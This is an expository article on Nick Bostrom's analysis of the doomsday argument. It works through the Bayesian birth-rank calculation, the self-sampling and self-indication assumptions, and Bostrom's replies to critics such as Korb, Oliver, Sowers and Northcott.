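# Nick Bostrom's analysis of the doomsday argument

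## Running the calculation and finding the premise it rests on

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how many humans will ever live. It starts from your birth rank, your place in the order in which all humans are born, which is about 60 billion for people alive around the year 2000. That rank is extraordinarily early if humanity spreads through the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, but fairly ordinary if humanity dies out in the next few centuries. Defenders conclude that your rank is evidence for the smaller total, and that people who ignore it underestimate the risk of early extinction.

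The astrophysicist Brandon Carter had the idea first. He presented it at a meeting in Cambridge in the early 1980s but did not publish it, for reasons he explains in *Doomsday Revisited* (Carter, 2022). He had assumed that the human population always grew exponentially, in which case about as many people have died as are now alive, and the end should come within a few generations. He then learned from United Nations figures that the doubling time had been shrinking, so the people who have ever lived outnumber the living by about ten to one. That made the conclusion milder but did not remove it. The philosopher John Leslie put the argument into print in 1989. Another astrophysicist, Richard Gott, independently found a version and published it in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993).

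The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the doomsday argument in an unpublished manuscript, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), which he later cites with the date 1997. *The Doomsday Argument is Alive and Kicking* (1999), published in *Mind*, defends the argument against two critics. *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (2001), published in *Synthese*, discusses the assumption behind it. In his book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom sets out a general theory of how to reason when the evidence depends on someone being there to have it. He thinks the doomsday argument ultimately fails, but he also thinks it is important not to reject it for the wrong reasons, so he begins by building the best version of it he can.

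### Two urns

Two identical-looking urns stand in front of you. One holds ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other holds a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You toss a fair coin to choose an urn, draw a ball from it at random, and read the number 7.

Before the draw, the probability that you had picked the ten-ball urn was 50%. That is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before you take a piece of evidence into account. The posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects them:

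P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall, which you get by adding up P(E | H) × P(H) for every hypothesis in play. The chance of drawing ball 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so:

P(ten balls | ball 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 99.999%

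Ball 7 is 100,000 times as likely to come from the small urn, and even odds turn into odds of 100,000 to 1.

A low number is evidence for the small urn because you are more likely to draw it from the small urn than from the large one. Bostrom makes this point in the early manuscript, in reply to the objection that every ball in the large urn has a one-in-a-million chance of being drawn, so drawing an improbable one can't prove much. If you had drawn ball 11 or ball 640,000, you would have known for certain that you had the large urn. Since a high number would have counted against the small urn, a low number has to count in its favour.

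### From 5% to 98%

Now put people in place of balls. In the sixth chapter of the book, *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom compares two hypotheses about the total number of humans who will ever have lived:

- H1: 200 billion
- H2: 200 trillion

Bostrom treats H1 and H2 as the only possibilities. He sets their prior probabilities from ordinary evidence about risks such as germ warfare and asteroids, leaving out birth rank for now. An optimist might give H1 5% and H2 95%.

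The next step is the one that matters. Treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans there will ever be. If H1 is true, your chance of holding any particular rank, including the 60 billionth, is 1 in 200 billion. If H2 is true, it is 1 in 200 trillion. So:

P(H1 | rank) = (5% × 1/200 billion) ÷ (5% × 1/200 billion + 95% × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 98%

You start with odds of 19 to 1 against the smaller total. Your rank is a thousand times as probable on the smaller total as on the larger, so the odds become about 53 to 1 in favour of the smaller.

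The calculation doesn't depend on your exact birth rank. Suppose you know only that you are among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain on H1 and has a probability of one in a thousand on H2, the same ratio as before. Carter estimates that the number of past humans is closer to 100 billion than 60 billion, and with his figure the answer is still 98%.

Nobody should read the 98% as a forecast, since a real prior would spread over a great many possible totals. But whatever the spread, hypotheses with fewer people gain ground on hypotheses with more, as long as they leave room for the people who have already lived. This is the probability shift, and it is all that Leslie and Bostrom take the argument to deliver. Bayes' theorem is not in dispute and the priors are yours to choose, so everything surprising in the result comes from the claim that your chance of having your rank is 1 divided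 by the total. (The urn analogy has its own critics. McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, argues that it departs from Carter's published reasoning.)

### Gott's shortcut and Leslie's priors

Gott makes a prediction without using any priors. He reasons that if there is nothing special about the moment at which you come across something, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime, so there is a 95% probability that you are in the middle 95% of it. At the start of that interval, one fortieth of the lifetime has passed and thirty-nine fortieths remain, so the future is 39 times as long as the past. At the end of the interval, the future is one thirty-ninth as long as the past. Gott applies these limits to almost anything.

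Gott first tried a 50% version of the rule on the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he saw it in 1969. He told a friend that it would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down twenty years later. For the human species, the calculation has to use births instead of years because the population has grown so much. With 60 billion births behind us, the rule gives between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more. The abstract of *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* puts the total lifetime of the species between 0.2 million and 8 million years. Gott also infers that our chance of colonising the galaxy is around one in a billion.

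The Berlin Wall prediction is weak evidence for Gott's rule, since a 50% interval should contain the truth half the time anyway. Bostrom's main objection is that the rule ignores anything else you know. Suppose, he suggests, that you belong to a gang that is going to blow up Stonehenge tonight. Stonehenge was about 3,868 years old when Gott saw it, so by his rule you should be 97.5% sure that it will stand for at least another 99 years. It would be silly to believe that. Gott could limit the rule to cases where we have no other relevant information, but then it wouldn't apply to humanity, because we know quite a lot about our prospects. The physicist Carlton Caves reached the same objection independently, and his *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) allows the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Bostrom also worries about timing. If you could have arrived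 before the thing began or after it ended, then finding it still there is some evidence that it lasts a long time, and Gott leaves that out.

Bostrom builds on Leslie's version because it takes prior probabilities into account. A person who is initially extremely confident of a long human future may stay fairly confident after the shift. Priors can also change. Leslie hopes that people who accept the argument will push for nuclear disarmament or an early-warning system for meteors, and success would be a reason to raise the odds of survival again.

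Leslie's support for the crucial step is looser. He says that without evidence to the contrary, you should think of your position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". This wording doesn't specify what your position should be typical of, or how typical it should be.

### The self-sampling assumption

Bostrom's more exact replacement is the self-sampling assumption, or SSA: you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. In a reply to a later critic, George Sowers, Bostrom, in *Beyond the Doomsday Argument*, writes it as a rule about credences, or degrees of belief:

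Cr(I have property P | a fraction p of my reference class has P) = p

Let P be the property of being the 60 billionth human. If there are 200 billion humans in total, one in 200 billion has that property, which is the figure used in the calculation. The rule does not require that anything physically placed you at random in your century. Bostrom mentions a time-travelling stork that might do this, but only as a joke, and he rejects the idea.

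The reference class is the set of observers from which, under SSA, you treat yourself as a random draw. In the calculation above, it was every human who will ever live, but SSA by itself does not specify which observers belong to it.

The fourth chapter of the book, *Thought Experiments Supporting the Self-Sampling Assumption*, starts its case for SSA with an example that hardly anyone disputes. In Dungeon, the whole world is a prison of a hundred cells with one prisoner in each. Ninety cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. You are a prisoner, you know all this, and you have to say how likely it is that your cell is blue. Most people answer 90%, which is what SSA gives.

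Bostrom supports the intuition with a betting argument. If every prisoner bets on blue, 90 of them win. This can't be the whole defence, because a rule that assigned the right colour to each prisoner by name would do even better, though no prisoner could know which such rule to pick. His stronger point is that 90% is the only credence in blue that the prisoners can share without exposing the group to a sure loss. If they all thought red and blue equally likely, each would accept an even one-dollar bet on red. Ninety would lose and ten would win, so the group would be certain to lose $80. The argument doesn't depend on how the prisoners came to be in their cells, and would hold even if they had been there since birth.

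Dungeon alone doesn't justify the doomsday calculation, because the calculation involves observers who live at different times. Leslie addresses this with an example in which three people get an emerald in one century and five thousand others get one in a later century. You have an emerald but don't know which century it is. The sensible bet is the later one, and the gap in time seems to make no difference.

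The reasoning is harder to extend to cases where the number of observers is unknown. Bostrom tests it with a thought experiment called Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine makes one room with a black-bearded man in it. If it lands heads, the machine makes two rooms, one with a black-bearded man in it and the other with a white-bearded man. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up. You wake in one of them. At first your credence in tails should be 1/2, because the coin is fair. Then the lights come on and you see that your beard is black.

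Bostrom shows that if you start with a credence of 1/2 in heads, you must lower it when you see that your beard is black. A white beard would have proved heads, and if one of the two possible observations would raise your credence in heads, the other must lower it. Otherwise you could expect, before looking, that your credence would rise, and it should already have been higher. How far it falls depends on SSA, which sets the probability of seeing a black beard equal to the fraction of observers who have one. That fraction is 1 on tails, where the only observer has a black beard, and 1/2 on heads, where one of two does.

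P(tails | black) = (1/2 × 1) ÷ (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

The probability of the small world has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. If tails stands for early extinction and the black beard for a low birth rank, this is the doomsday calculation with a factor of two in place of a factor of a thousand. The one way to end up at 1/2 without contradicting yourself is to give the small world a probability of 1/3 in the dark, on the ground that your existence is already evidence for the world with more people. This is the self-indication assumption, which Bostrom sets aside at this stage.

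Suppose that on heads the machine puts a rock in the second room instead of a white-bearded man, and you learn that you are the man in the first room. Your credence in tails should now be 1/2, because you could never have found yourself being the rock. So your credence depends on the reference class, that is, on whether the thing in the other room counts as one of the observers you might have been, even though you know you aren't it. Rocks are easy to exclude, but Bostrom is less sure about gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals and superintelligent computers.

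### The missing state of ignorance

The men in Incubator can spend a while in the dark wondering what color their beards are, but nobody has ever wondered whether they were the 60 billionth human or the 60 trillionth. Does this difference matter to the doomsday argument?

The method works even if you never had a moment of ignorance about your ball's number, provided it is clear what that moment would have been like. Bostrom illustrates this with Mr. Simpson, who has drawn ball 7 and insists that the urn is still equally likely to hold ten balls or a million. Asked what chance he would have given to number 7 before looking, Simpson says one in ten if he had known the urn held ten balls, and one in a million if he had known it held a million. Combined with his even starting odds, these answers commit him to a 99.999% probability that the urn holds ten balls, since the order in which he considers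 his evidence should make no difference to his conclusion.

To do the same to a doomsday sceptic, you have to describe a situation that meets three conditions. First, the sceptic does not know their birth rank in it. Second, they agree that the probabilities used in the argument would be rational to hold in that situation. Third, adding their birth rank to what they know there would give them all the relevant information they have now.

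Bostrom asks what you would believe if you didn't know whether there had ever been clouds in the sky. The question has no answer until someone specifies why you don't know, and there are many possible reasons. You might never have been outdoors, or you might suspect that the white things up there are cotton candy. Ignorance of your birth rank looks at least as hard to specify. Your estimate of the risk from engineered germs or nuclear weapons depends on knowing roughly what technology exists, and anyone who knows that has a good idea of when they are living.

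In the early manuscript, and again in the reply to Sowers, Bostrom uses an "amnesia chamber", in which you have forgotten your rank and are about to learn it. The shift follows as it does in Incubator. To fix the priors, he suggests a story about a huge bomb at the centre of the Earth, which a random mechanism will set off after either 100 billion or 100 trillion births. The story works because the bomb replaces everything we actually know about our prospects, and the sceptic would have to keep that knowledge.

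In the sixth chapter he makes a cleverer attempt, which involves aliens. Suppose scientists find strong evidence that ours is one of a million intelligent species, all much alike in nature and population size. You now have no idea of your rank among all observers in the universe, so you apply SSA. Later the scientists conclude that we are alone after all. Your evidence is then the same as it is today, except that you have been through a period of ignorance, and the doomsday shift appears to follow.

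As Bostrom points out, Simpson knows throughout the story that he is about the 60 billionth human, but he doesn't know where the human species comes in the sequence of species. He can therefore spread his credence evenly over the possible positions of the species while refusing to spread it over positions within the species. When he hears that we are alone, a rank of 60 billion is as probable for him on a total of 200 trillion as on a total of 200 billion, so his credences in the two totals don't change.

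Bostrom calls this a loose end and says he means it as neither an attack on the argument nor a defence of it. Someone may yet describe a situation that works. The failure to find one doesn't affect people who already find it obvious that they should treat their rank like a numbered ball. But sceptics who don't share that intuition have so far not contradicted themselves, whereas Simpson would if he refused to draw the inference about his urn.

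### Conclusions other than early extinction

The shift concerns the number of births in a reference class. Even if you accept it, several quite different futures fit a low number, so Bostrom prefers to state the result as a choice among possibilities.

Your prior probability for early extinction may be so low that the probability stays low after the update. In the two-hypothesis example, a person who gave H1 one chance in 100,000 would end up giving it about 1%.

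Under H1, humanity could still survive for an extremely long time if its population shrinks enough. H1 leaves 140 billion births still to come. At 140 million a year, a little above the present rate, they would run out in a thousand years. At a million a year, they would last 140,000 years, and they would last even longer with a smaller population.

Our descendants may also change so much, through evolution or by re-engineering themselves, that they no longer belong in our reference class. The argument would then give us reason to expect that change before vastly more humans have lived than have so far, and it would imply nothing about the fate of whoever comes afterwards.

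There may also be infinitely many humans. In that case every human is infinitely early, there is no fraction 1/N to put into Bayes' theorem, and Bostrom finds it unclear what the argument means.

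## Testing the objections in the 1999 Mind paper

In his 1999 *Mind* paper, Bostrom answered Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver, whose *A Refutation of the Doomsday Argument* had appeared in the journal a year earlier. He sorts their remarks into five objections and replies to each. He revised the replies for the seventh chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, where he says he has probably met over a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another.

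### A poor track record

Korb and Oliver hold that a good inductive method must do better than a coin flip. They imagine a population that dies out after 1,000 people, in which each person bets that the total will be at most twice their rank. Everyone from the 500th person onwards wins, which gives 501 wins and 499 losses. Korb and Oliver call this a lousy record.

Betting that the total number of people is at most twice one's rank still does slightly better than a coin toss, and Bostrom points out that the margin is thin because of the choice of bet. Someone who accepts the doomsday argument should expect only a small gain from this bet at even odds. If all 1,000 people instead bet that the total is at most three times their rank, 667 of them win, and if they bet on at most thirty times, 967 win.

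Korb and Oliver replied in a short paper, *Comment on Nick Bostrom's 'the doomsday argument is alive and kicking'* (1999). They first object that the advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the population grows. This is true of the doubling bet, but the tripling bet wins about two times in three however large the population is. Their second objection involves Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone with inconsistent credences. Korb and Oliver think believers in the doomsday argument are trying to rescue bad principles by declining the bets that follow from them, which doesn't work. In the book, Bostrom answers that the victim of a Dutch book is bound to lose money, while these believers expect to gain it. At a dollar a bet, the thousand of them together end up two dollars ahead.

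A related objection is that a Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been badly wrong about us. This is true, but if everyone guesses that they are not in the first tenth of all humans, 90% of them are right. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare the unlucky early humans to a statistician with a freak data set, whose calculation can be correct and still favour the wrong answer. They acknowledge that the statistician's other data sets are hypothetical, whereas the other humans really exist.

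So the first objection fails. But a sceptic is asking why you should regard yourself as equally likely to be any human, and the success rates can't justify that because they already count every human equally.

### Your own life span

Korb and Oliver also apply the argument to a single life. They number the minutes from the moment you first realised that the argument might apply to your own life span. If you are in minute one, they say, you should expect to die before you finish their article.

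Bostrom's first reply is that the objection leaves out the prior. Your age and health make death in the next half hour extremely improbable, so even a large shift shouldn't make you expect it. But this reply isn't enough. A healthy adult with a one in a thousand chance of dying this year has about one chance in 17.5 million of dying in the next half hour. Being in minute one is 700,000 times as probable if your life ends in thirty minutes as it is if you live another forty years, or 21 million minutes. This raises the chance of dying in the next half hour to about 4%. You would still expect to finish the article, but 4% is far too high to believe.

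Bostrom thinks there should be no shift here, for two reasons. First, Korb and Oliver assume without argument that the reference class contains only moments at which someone is aware of the doomsday argument. He illustrates the second, more interesting reason with an example about aliens.

Suppose you know that there are a million small civilisations, with 200 billion people each, and a million large ones, with 200 trillion each. Humanity is one of them, but you don't know which kind. As before, your prior probability that it is small is 5%.

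Next, take into account that you are human. Under SSA, you are a thousand times as likely to find yourself in a given civilisation if it is large, because it has a thousand times as many people in it:

P(small | human) = (5% × 200 billion) ÷ (5% × 200 billion + 95% × 200 trillion) ≈ 0.0053%

Humanity now looks almost certain to last. Finally, take into account that you are among the first 200 billion humans. This is certain if humanity is small and has a probability of one in a thousand if it is large:

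P(small | human and early) = (0.0053% × 1) ÷ (0.0053% × 1 + 99.9947% × 1/1,000) ≈ 5%

The doomsday shift exactly cancels the earlier shift, leaving you with the prior probabilities. Every civilisation, large or small, has the same number of early members, so being an early member of yours is no evidence of its size.

If you had left the aliens out of the calculation, you would have mistakenly gone from 5% to 98%. Bostrom calls beings "outsiders" if they belong in the reference class but are left out of the calculation. His no-outsider requirement is that there should be none when you apply SSA. Leslie rejects this requirement, which Bostrom thinks is a mistake. The aliens don't need to physically influence Earth for this to work, since they change only what you should believe.

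In an earlier draft of the *Mind* paper, Bostrom treats the requirement as a matter of degree, saying that the compensation becomes more nearly exact as the number of aliens rises and is exact when the number is infinite. Under SSA, if there are A outsiders, your chance of being the 60 billionth human is 1 divided by (total humans + A). If A is zero, the odds of the smaller human total rise by a factor of a thousand. If A is 200 trillion, they rise by a factor of about two.

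Bostrom says that the possibility of aliens does not by itself defeat the doomsday argument. The cancellation in his example depends on knowing what proportion of species are small. If you don't know the proportion, your early position is evidence about it. Everyone would be early in their species if every species were small, but only one observer in a thousand would be if every species were large. You should therefore raise your estimate of the proportion of species that die out early, and so also the probability that ours will.

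For your own life span, the outsiders are other people's observer-moments, the brief time-segments that make up their lives. We know that billions of other people exist and roughly how long they live, so the cancellation applies in full and the 4% goes back to one in 17.5 million. The second objection therefore fails, but it also shows that the doomsday argument depends on a condition its defenders can't check.

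### A sample of one

Korb and Oliver's third objection is that a sample of one is "catastrophically" small, so the prior will always dominate. They admit that the two-urn case is an exception, but they think a big shift in probability needs an artificially short list of hypotheses.

Bostrom replies that, by Bayes' theorem, a single observation can make an initially improbable hypothesis almost certain, however many alternatives there are, if the observation is improbable enough on all of them. For example, if you discovered that your rank was 200 billion, you would rule out every smaller total.

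This refutes the claim that one observation can never matter much. But the doomsday argument needs a low rank to be strong evidence for a small total, and his example shows only that a high rank can prove a large one. No rank can prove a small total. A low rank can at most raise the odds of a total of 200 billion over one of 200 trillion by a factor of a thousand, though that is still a large effect for one observation.

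### A larger hypothesis space

The fourth objection is that you can delay the expected end of humanity as long as you like by considering more hypotheses. Korb and Oliver give the same prior probability to every total number of people up to some maximum, and raising that maximum raises the number they expect.

If this objection worked, Bostrom says, it would work against any prediction of extinction, including one with no connection to birth ranks. Someone who feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis could have reassured themselves by thinking of larger populations. The prior depends on the actual dangers, whether or not you accept the doomsday argument, and a uniform prior doesn't even roughly approximate it. Bostrom finds it obvious that a total population between 100 and 200 billion is far more probable than one in a particular band of the same width above 10^20.

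Bostrom adds that the shift is large even in Korb and Oliver's own example. They consider total populations of 1 billion, 2 billion and so on up to 2,048 billion, with your rank at 60 billion. He says the expected population is 994 billion before the argument is applied and 562 billion after, a fall of over 43%.

These two figures measure different things, a slip that makes Bostrom's case look slightly weaker than it is. The first, which a note in the book calculates as (2,048 − 60) × 0.5, is the expected number of future births in billions. The second is the expected total, including past births. Before the argument, the expected total is halfway between 60 and 2,048 billion, or 1,054 billion, so comparing totals gives a fall of 47%. Comparing only future births gives a fall from 994 to 502 billion, almost exactly half.

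Critics have kept raising the objection anyway. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, assigns every possible total the same prior probability and compares two ranges, 10^11 to 10^12 and 10^17 to 10^18. After taking birth rank into account, he finds them equally probable and concludes that rank tells us nothing about the total beyond a minimum. But the higher range contains a million times as many totals, so under his prior it started out a million times as probable. His conclusion is therefore wrong, because taking rank into account raised the odds of the lower range relative to the higher one by a factor of a million, which is a very large doomsday shift.

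The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz does a similar calculation more carefully in *Reasoning about doom*. He spreads his prior evenly over totals from 1 to 10^100, and after the update the probability of each total that is still possible is inversely proportional to its size. A total of exactly 10^11 is then about as probable as all the totals from 10^14 to 10^14 + 1,000 combined. Schwarz doubts that this should disturb anyone. He also objects that the argument leaves out most of what we know, such as the fact that the population has been growing, which favours larger futures.

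Bostrom can agree with nearly all of this, since what we know about population growth belongs in the prior. Leslie accepts the argument and still thinks there is a 70% chance that we will colonise the galaxy. But neither a long list of hypotheses nor an optimistic prior can remove the shift.

### Genes and birth order

Korb and Oliver's last objection is that nobody is a random draw from the species, because our bodies have a nearly fixed place in evolutionary history. Your DNA could not have existed before your ancestors' DNA.

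Bostrom accepts the biological point, but how you learn your birth rank doesn't change what it is evidence for. You could look it up if scientists had a table matching every genome to a rank, work it out from the date, or estimate it roughly from the fact that you wear contact lenses.

He then borrows a thought experiment from Leslie. A plan calls for raising two batches of people in different centuries, three of one sex and five thousand of the other. You are one of them and are female, but you don't know which sex the large batch was. If everyone bets that the large batch was of their own sex, five thousand people win and three lose. If everyone says that their genes settled their sex anyway and treats the question as a toss-up, about half lose. It is sensible to be almost certain that the large batch was female, even though you could not have been born with male genes.

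That is a good answer to an objection about genes, but it doesn't fully justify the doomsday calculation, because the total is 5,003 people whichever sex was in the majority. The emerald example had the same limitation. Bostrom notes that many reference classes would give the right result here, so the example doesn't help in choosing one.

In the book, Bostrom considers how the other things you know about yourself affect the argument, using the example of a Swede on the Stockholm subway with a Swedish passport in his pocket. The Swede obviously shouldn't conclude that he is probably American just because there are more Americans. But if he had no idea which country had more people, being Swedish would give him some evidence that Sweden did, and reading his own genome wouldn't weaken that evidence.

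Lampton applies the objection to ideas instead of genes. People could only discover the doomsday argument after they had writing, mathematics and probability, so the date of its discovery depends on the past and not on how long humanity will last. He expects that we may soon outgrow it. In the early draft, Bostrom considers a case that gives the objection some support. Suppose the reference class contains only people who think about the doomsday argument, and we have good reason to believe that nobody will think about it in the distant future. Everyone in the class then has a low birth rank however long humanity lasts, so there is no probability shift. Lampton would need to defend that reference class, but he doesn't.

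### Sowers and the amnesia chamber

George Sowers raised a different objection in *The Demise of the Doomsday Argument* (*Mind*, 2002). He argued that in true random sampling, every result must be equally probable whenever you take the sample. With birth ranks, however, you can "draw" a seven only after a four has become impossible and before a ten becomes possible.

He asks you to imagine that your boss wants to know whether an urn holds ten balls or a million. You start taking them out one by one, and you have counted seven when the boss comes back for your answer. All you can say is that there are at least seven. By analogy, all we can say about humanity is that there will have been at least 60 billion of us, which is equally certain on either hypothesis.

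Bostrom replies that what you should infer depends on when the boss was likely to return. If you would probably have had time to finish the small urn, then stopping at exactly ten was especially likely, and by Sowers's analogy we should suspect that we are the last humans. To avoid this odd result, Bostrom stipulates that every stopping point up to the number of balls is equally likely, and the doomsday shift reappears. Sowers could fairly object to this stipulation, because if the boss's return has nothing to do with the urn, being interrupted at seven gives you no information about which urn it is. It remains open whether having a birth rank is more like an interrupted count or a random draw.

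Bostrom's better reply returns to the amnesia chamber. Suppose you know there only that the total number of people is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and you are then told that your rank is no higher than 100 billion. That was certain if the total is 100 billion. To avoid any shift in your probabilities, you would have to say it was also certain if the total is 100 trillion. You would then have been completely sure that you were not one of the 99.9 trillion later people, even though you had no idea of your rank. That is unreasonable. Bostrom doesn't need the exact figure from SSA to get a small shift toward the smaller total, because any probability below 1 for such a rank on the larger total is enough.

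Sowers arrives at a probability of 1 by mistakenly treating "my rank is n" as equivalent to "at least n people will have existed". For example, at least one person has existed, but you are not the first person.

To test whether time makes a difference, Bostrom enlarges Incubator to a hundred numbered cells. The machine fills the first ten on tails and all of them on heads. In one version, everybody exists on the same day. In the other, the machine makes one person a day and kills them that evening, so cell 7 is occupied only on day 7. People don't learn their cell number until noon. In the morning, someone in the second version knows that the day and the cell go together, but they know neither, so they should have the same credences as someone in the first version. If they then learn only that they are in one of the first ten cells, SSA raises the probability of tails from 1/2 to 10/11 in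 both versions.

This answers the objection that no random sampling takes place. Brewer and colleagues make the same point with the Monty Hall problem, where you can assign each of the three doors a probability of one third without believing that anyone chose the door at random. They also get the factor of 1/N after conditioning on every detail of a person's life, but only because their method includes a sampling step.

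The chamber is less convincing to someone who doubts that forgetting and relearning your rank returns you to your current epistemic position. Bostrom comes to share this doubt, and his own solution depends on it. *Sorting out the anti-doomsday arguments* (Adams 2007) also rejects Sowers's claim. It shows that the ball-counting case has the same structure as a model Dennis Dieks had already proposed against the doomsday argument, but it leaves open whether the doomsday argument itself succeeds.

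### Can ordinary evidence trump the shift?

In *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument*, Northcott sets the earlier replies aside and considers a case where the ordinary evidence is very good. Astronomers discover a large asteroid that will reach us in a few days. They are confident that it has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth, and a hit would kill everyone. If the doomsday argument changes that figure, we are overruling the astronomers on the basis of an armchair argument, and if it doesn't, the argument is irrelevant. Northcott says that the evidence trumps the doomsday argument.

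He presents the argument as a second, rival estimate. Since it leads us to expect far more than a few days, he thinks it would lower the chance of a collision. He then combines the two estimates, weighting each by its precision. If the astronomers' estimate is 0.5, the doomsday argument gives 0.001, and both are equally precise, the combined figure is about 0.25. If the doomsday estimate has a standard deviation a hundred times larger, the combined figure is 0.49995, almost the same as the astronomers' estimate.

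Bostrom's version of the argument takes whatever probability you already have and multiplies the odds, so it doesn't supply a rival estimate to average with yours. The update applies however precise the 50% is. The 50% from a fair coin is about as well founded as a probability can be, and drawing ball 7 still turned it into 99.999%.

Northcott also has the direction wrong for this version. A collision would stop the total at about 60 billion, the smallest total that fits your rank, so the argument makes a collision more probable. If a miss would lead to a total of 200 billion, the probability of a collision rises from 50% to 77%. If a miss would lead to 200 trillion, it rises to 99.97%.

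Put this way, his example is more awkward for the doomsday argument than he realised. He imagines a second asteroid on a similar course towards Mars, with the same physical evidence and the same 50% chance of impact. A believer in the argument would have to be nearly certain that the Earth will be hit, but still give Mars a 50% chance. Schwarz has a similar case, in which a device will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of a physical constant is even, and ensure that humanity survives for millions of years if it is odd. There are only two outcomes, so nobody can object to the choice of hypotheses. According to the doomsday argument, our early birth ranks should make us almost sure that the digit is even.

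Northcott allows one way out: applying the doomsday argument before considering any empirical evidence. Everything we have since learned about asteroids, volcanoes and human evolution may then have outweighed it. But as he admits, the order doesn't change the numbers. Good evidence can outweigh the factor from your rank, but it can't remove it. The asteroid example is a strong reason to doubt that we should reason as if we were random draws from all humans. But if we accept that we should, the example doesn't reveal a mistake in the calculation.

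### What Bostrom claimed in 1999

In the *Mind* paper, Bostrom claims that all five of Korb and Oliver's objections fail and that it will take more work to find out "what, if anything, is wrong" with the reasoning. He doesn't claim that the argument is sound. He calls the choice of reference class a serious unsolved problem for anyone who accepts the argument, and none of his five replies depends on a solution to it.

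## Testing the two simplest sampling rules

Korb and Oliver's objections do not defeat the doomsday calculation, but it still depends on using the self-sampling assumption (SSA) alone to reason about your place among observers. If you add the self-indication assumption (SIA), the shift toward early doom disappears. Bostrom rejects SIA, but he also finds that SSA alone, applied to every observer who will ever exist, leads to some very strange advice.

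### How SIA cancels the shift

According to the self-indication assumption, or SIA, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to how many they imply. The thought is that a world with more people has more places that could have been yours. If P(n) is the prior probability that there will be n observers in total, then:

P(n | I exist) ∝ n × P(n)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". You then learn your birth rank. Under SSA, the probability of having that rank is 1/n for every total large enough to include it, so:

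P(n | I exist and have this rank) ∝ 1/n × n × P(n) = P(n)

The two factors cancel, whatever the prior was. In the example with 200 billion and 200 trillion humans, SIA lowers the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 0.0053%, and learning your rank then raises it back to 5%. The same figures came up in the alien civilisations example, but there you knew that the large civilisations existed. Here the extra people are merely possible, and SIA gives the same result.

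Dennis Dieks used an early version of this reply in 1992. Kopf, Krtous and Page showed in 1994 that the cancellation is exact, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have discovered it independently in 1999. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), the cosmologist Ken Olum gives several arguments for SIA and tries to answer the objections to it.

Accepting SIA just to get rid of the doomsday shift would beg the question, so SIA needs independent arguments. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says the fact that SIA cancels the shift could still count in its favor if there were no other coherent way to avoid the doomsday conclusion, but he thinks there is one.

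### The Presumptuous Philosopher

If you don't know your birth rank, nothing cancels the boost that SIA gives to large populations. Suppose that in Incubator, heads produces a million people instead of two. While the room is still dark, SIA makes you 99.9999% sure of heads. Even if the chance of heads was only one in a thousand, SIA would make you 99.9% sure. Bostrom finds this wrong because if the coin landed tails, you are the one person the machine made, so nothing you have seen counts against tails.

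His best-known example is the Presumptuous Philosopher. It is the year 2100, and physicists have narrowed their search for a theory of everything to two equally plausible candidates. T1 implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. By SIA, the odds are already:

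P(T2 | I exist) ÷ P(T1 | I exist) = (1/2 × 10^36) ÷ (1/2 × 10^24) = 10^12

SIA makes T2 a trillion times as probable as T1. Bostrom thinks no physicist should accept this, and he can't see a relevant difference between this case and Incubator. The problem is worse if one theory says the universe contains infinitely many observers and the other says finitely many. SIA then makes you certain of the infinite universe, as long as it had some probability to begin with. Bostrom thinks whether there are infinitely many observers is an open scientific question, and that you can't settle it just by noticing that you exist.

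He also explains where he thinks SIA goes wrong. Imagine that a messenger picks someone at random from all possible people, checks whether that person exists, and reports that they do. That would be good evidence for a large population, because the messenger might have found that the person didn't exist. But you could not have discovered that you don't exist. Only actual observers ever treat themselves as samples, so Bostrom thinks you should treat yourself as a sample of actual observers. Your existence is evidence against a hypothesis that says there would probably be nobody at all, but it doesn't favour a trillion people over a thousand.

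### Olum's defence

Olum imagines an experiment in which a large pool of subjects wait in separate rooms while an experimenter tosses a fair coin. She needs ten of them if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and she puts the ones she picks in numbered rooms. If she picks at random, you should be 99% sure of tails once you are picked, but only 50% sure once you find you are in one of the first ten rooms. If she has instead promised to include you whatever the result, being included is no evidence about the coin, and finding yourself in one of the first ten rooms should make you 99% sure of heads.

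The doomsday argument treats us like the subject with the promise. Olum objects that the experimenter can't make this promise to everyone. At most ten people can have it, and on tails the other 990 are there by luck. Since everyone in the real world should be able to reason in the same way, he thinks existence is more like being picked at random. The comparison is imperfect because subjects who aren't picked are still in the waiting room and can find out that they weren't picked, unlike people who never exist.

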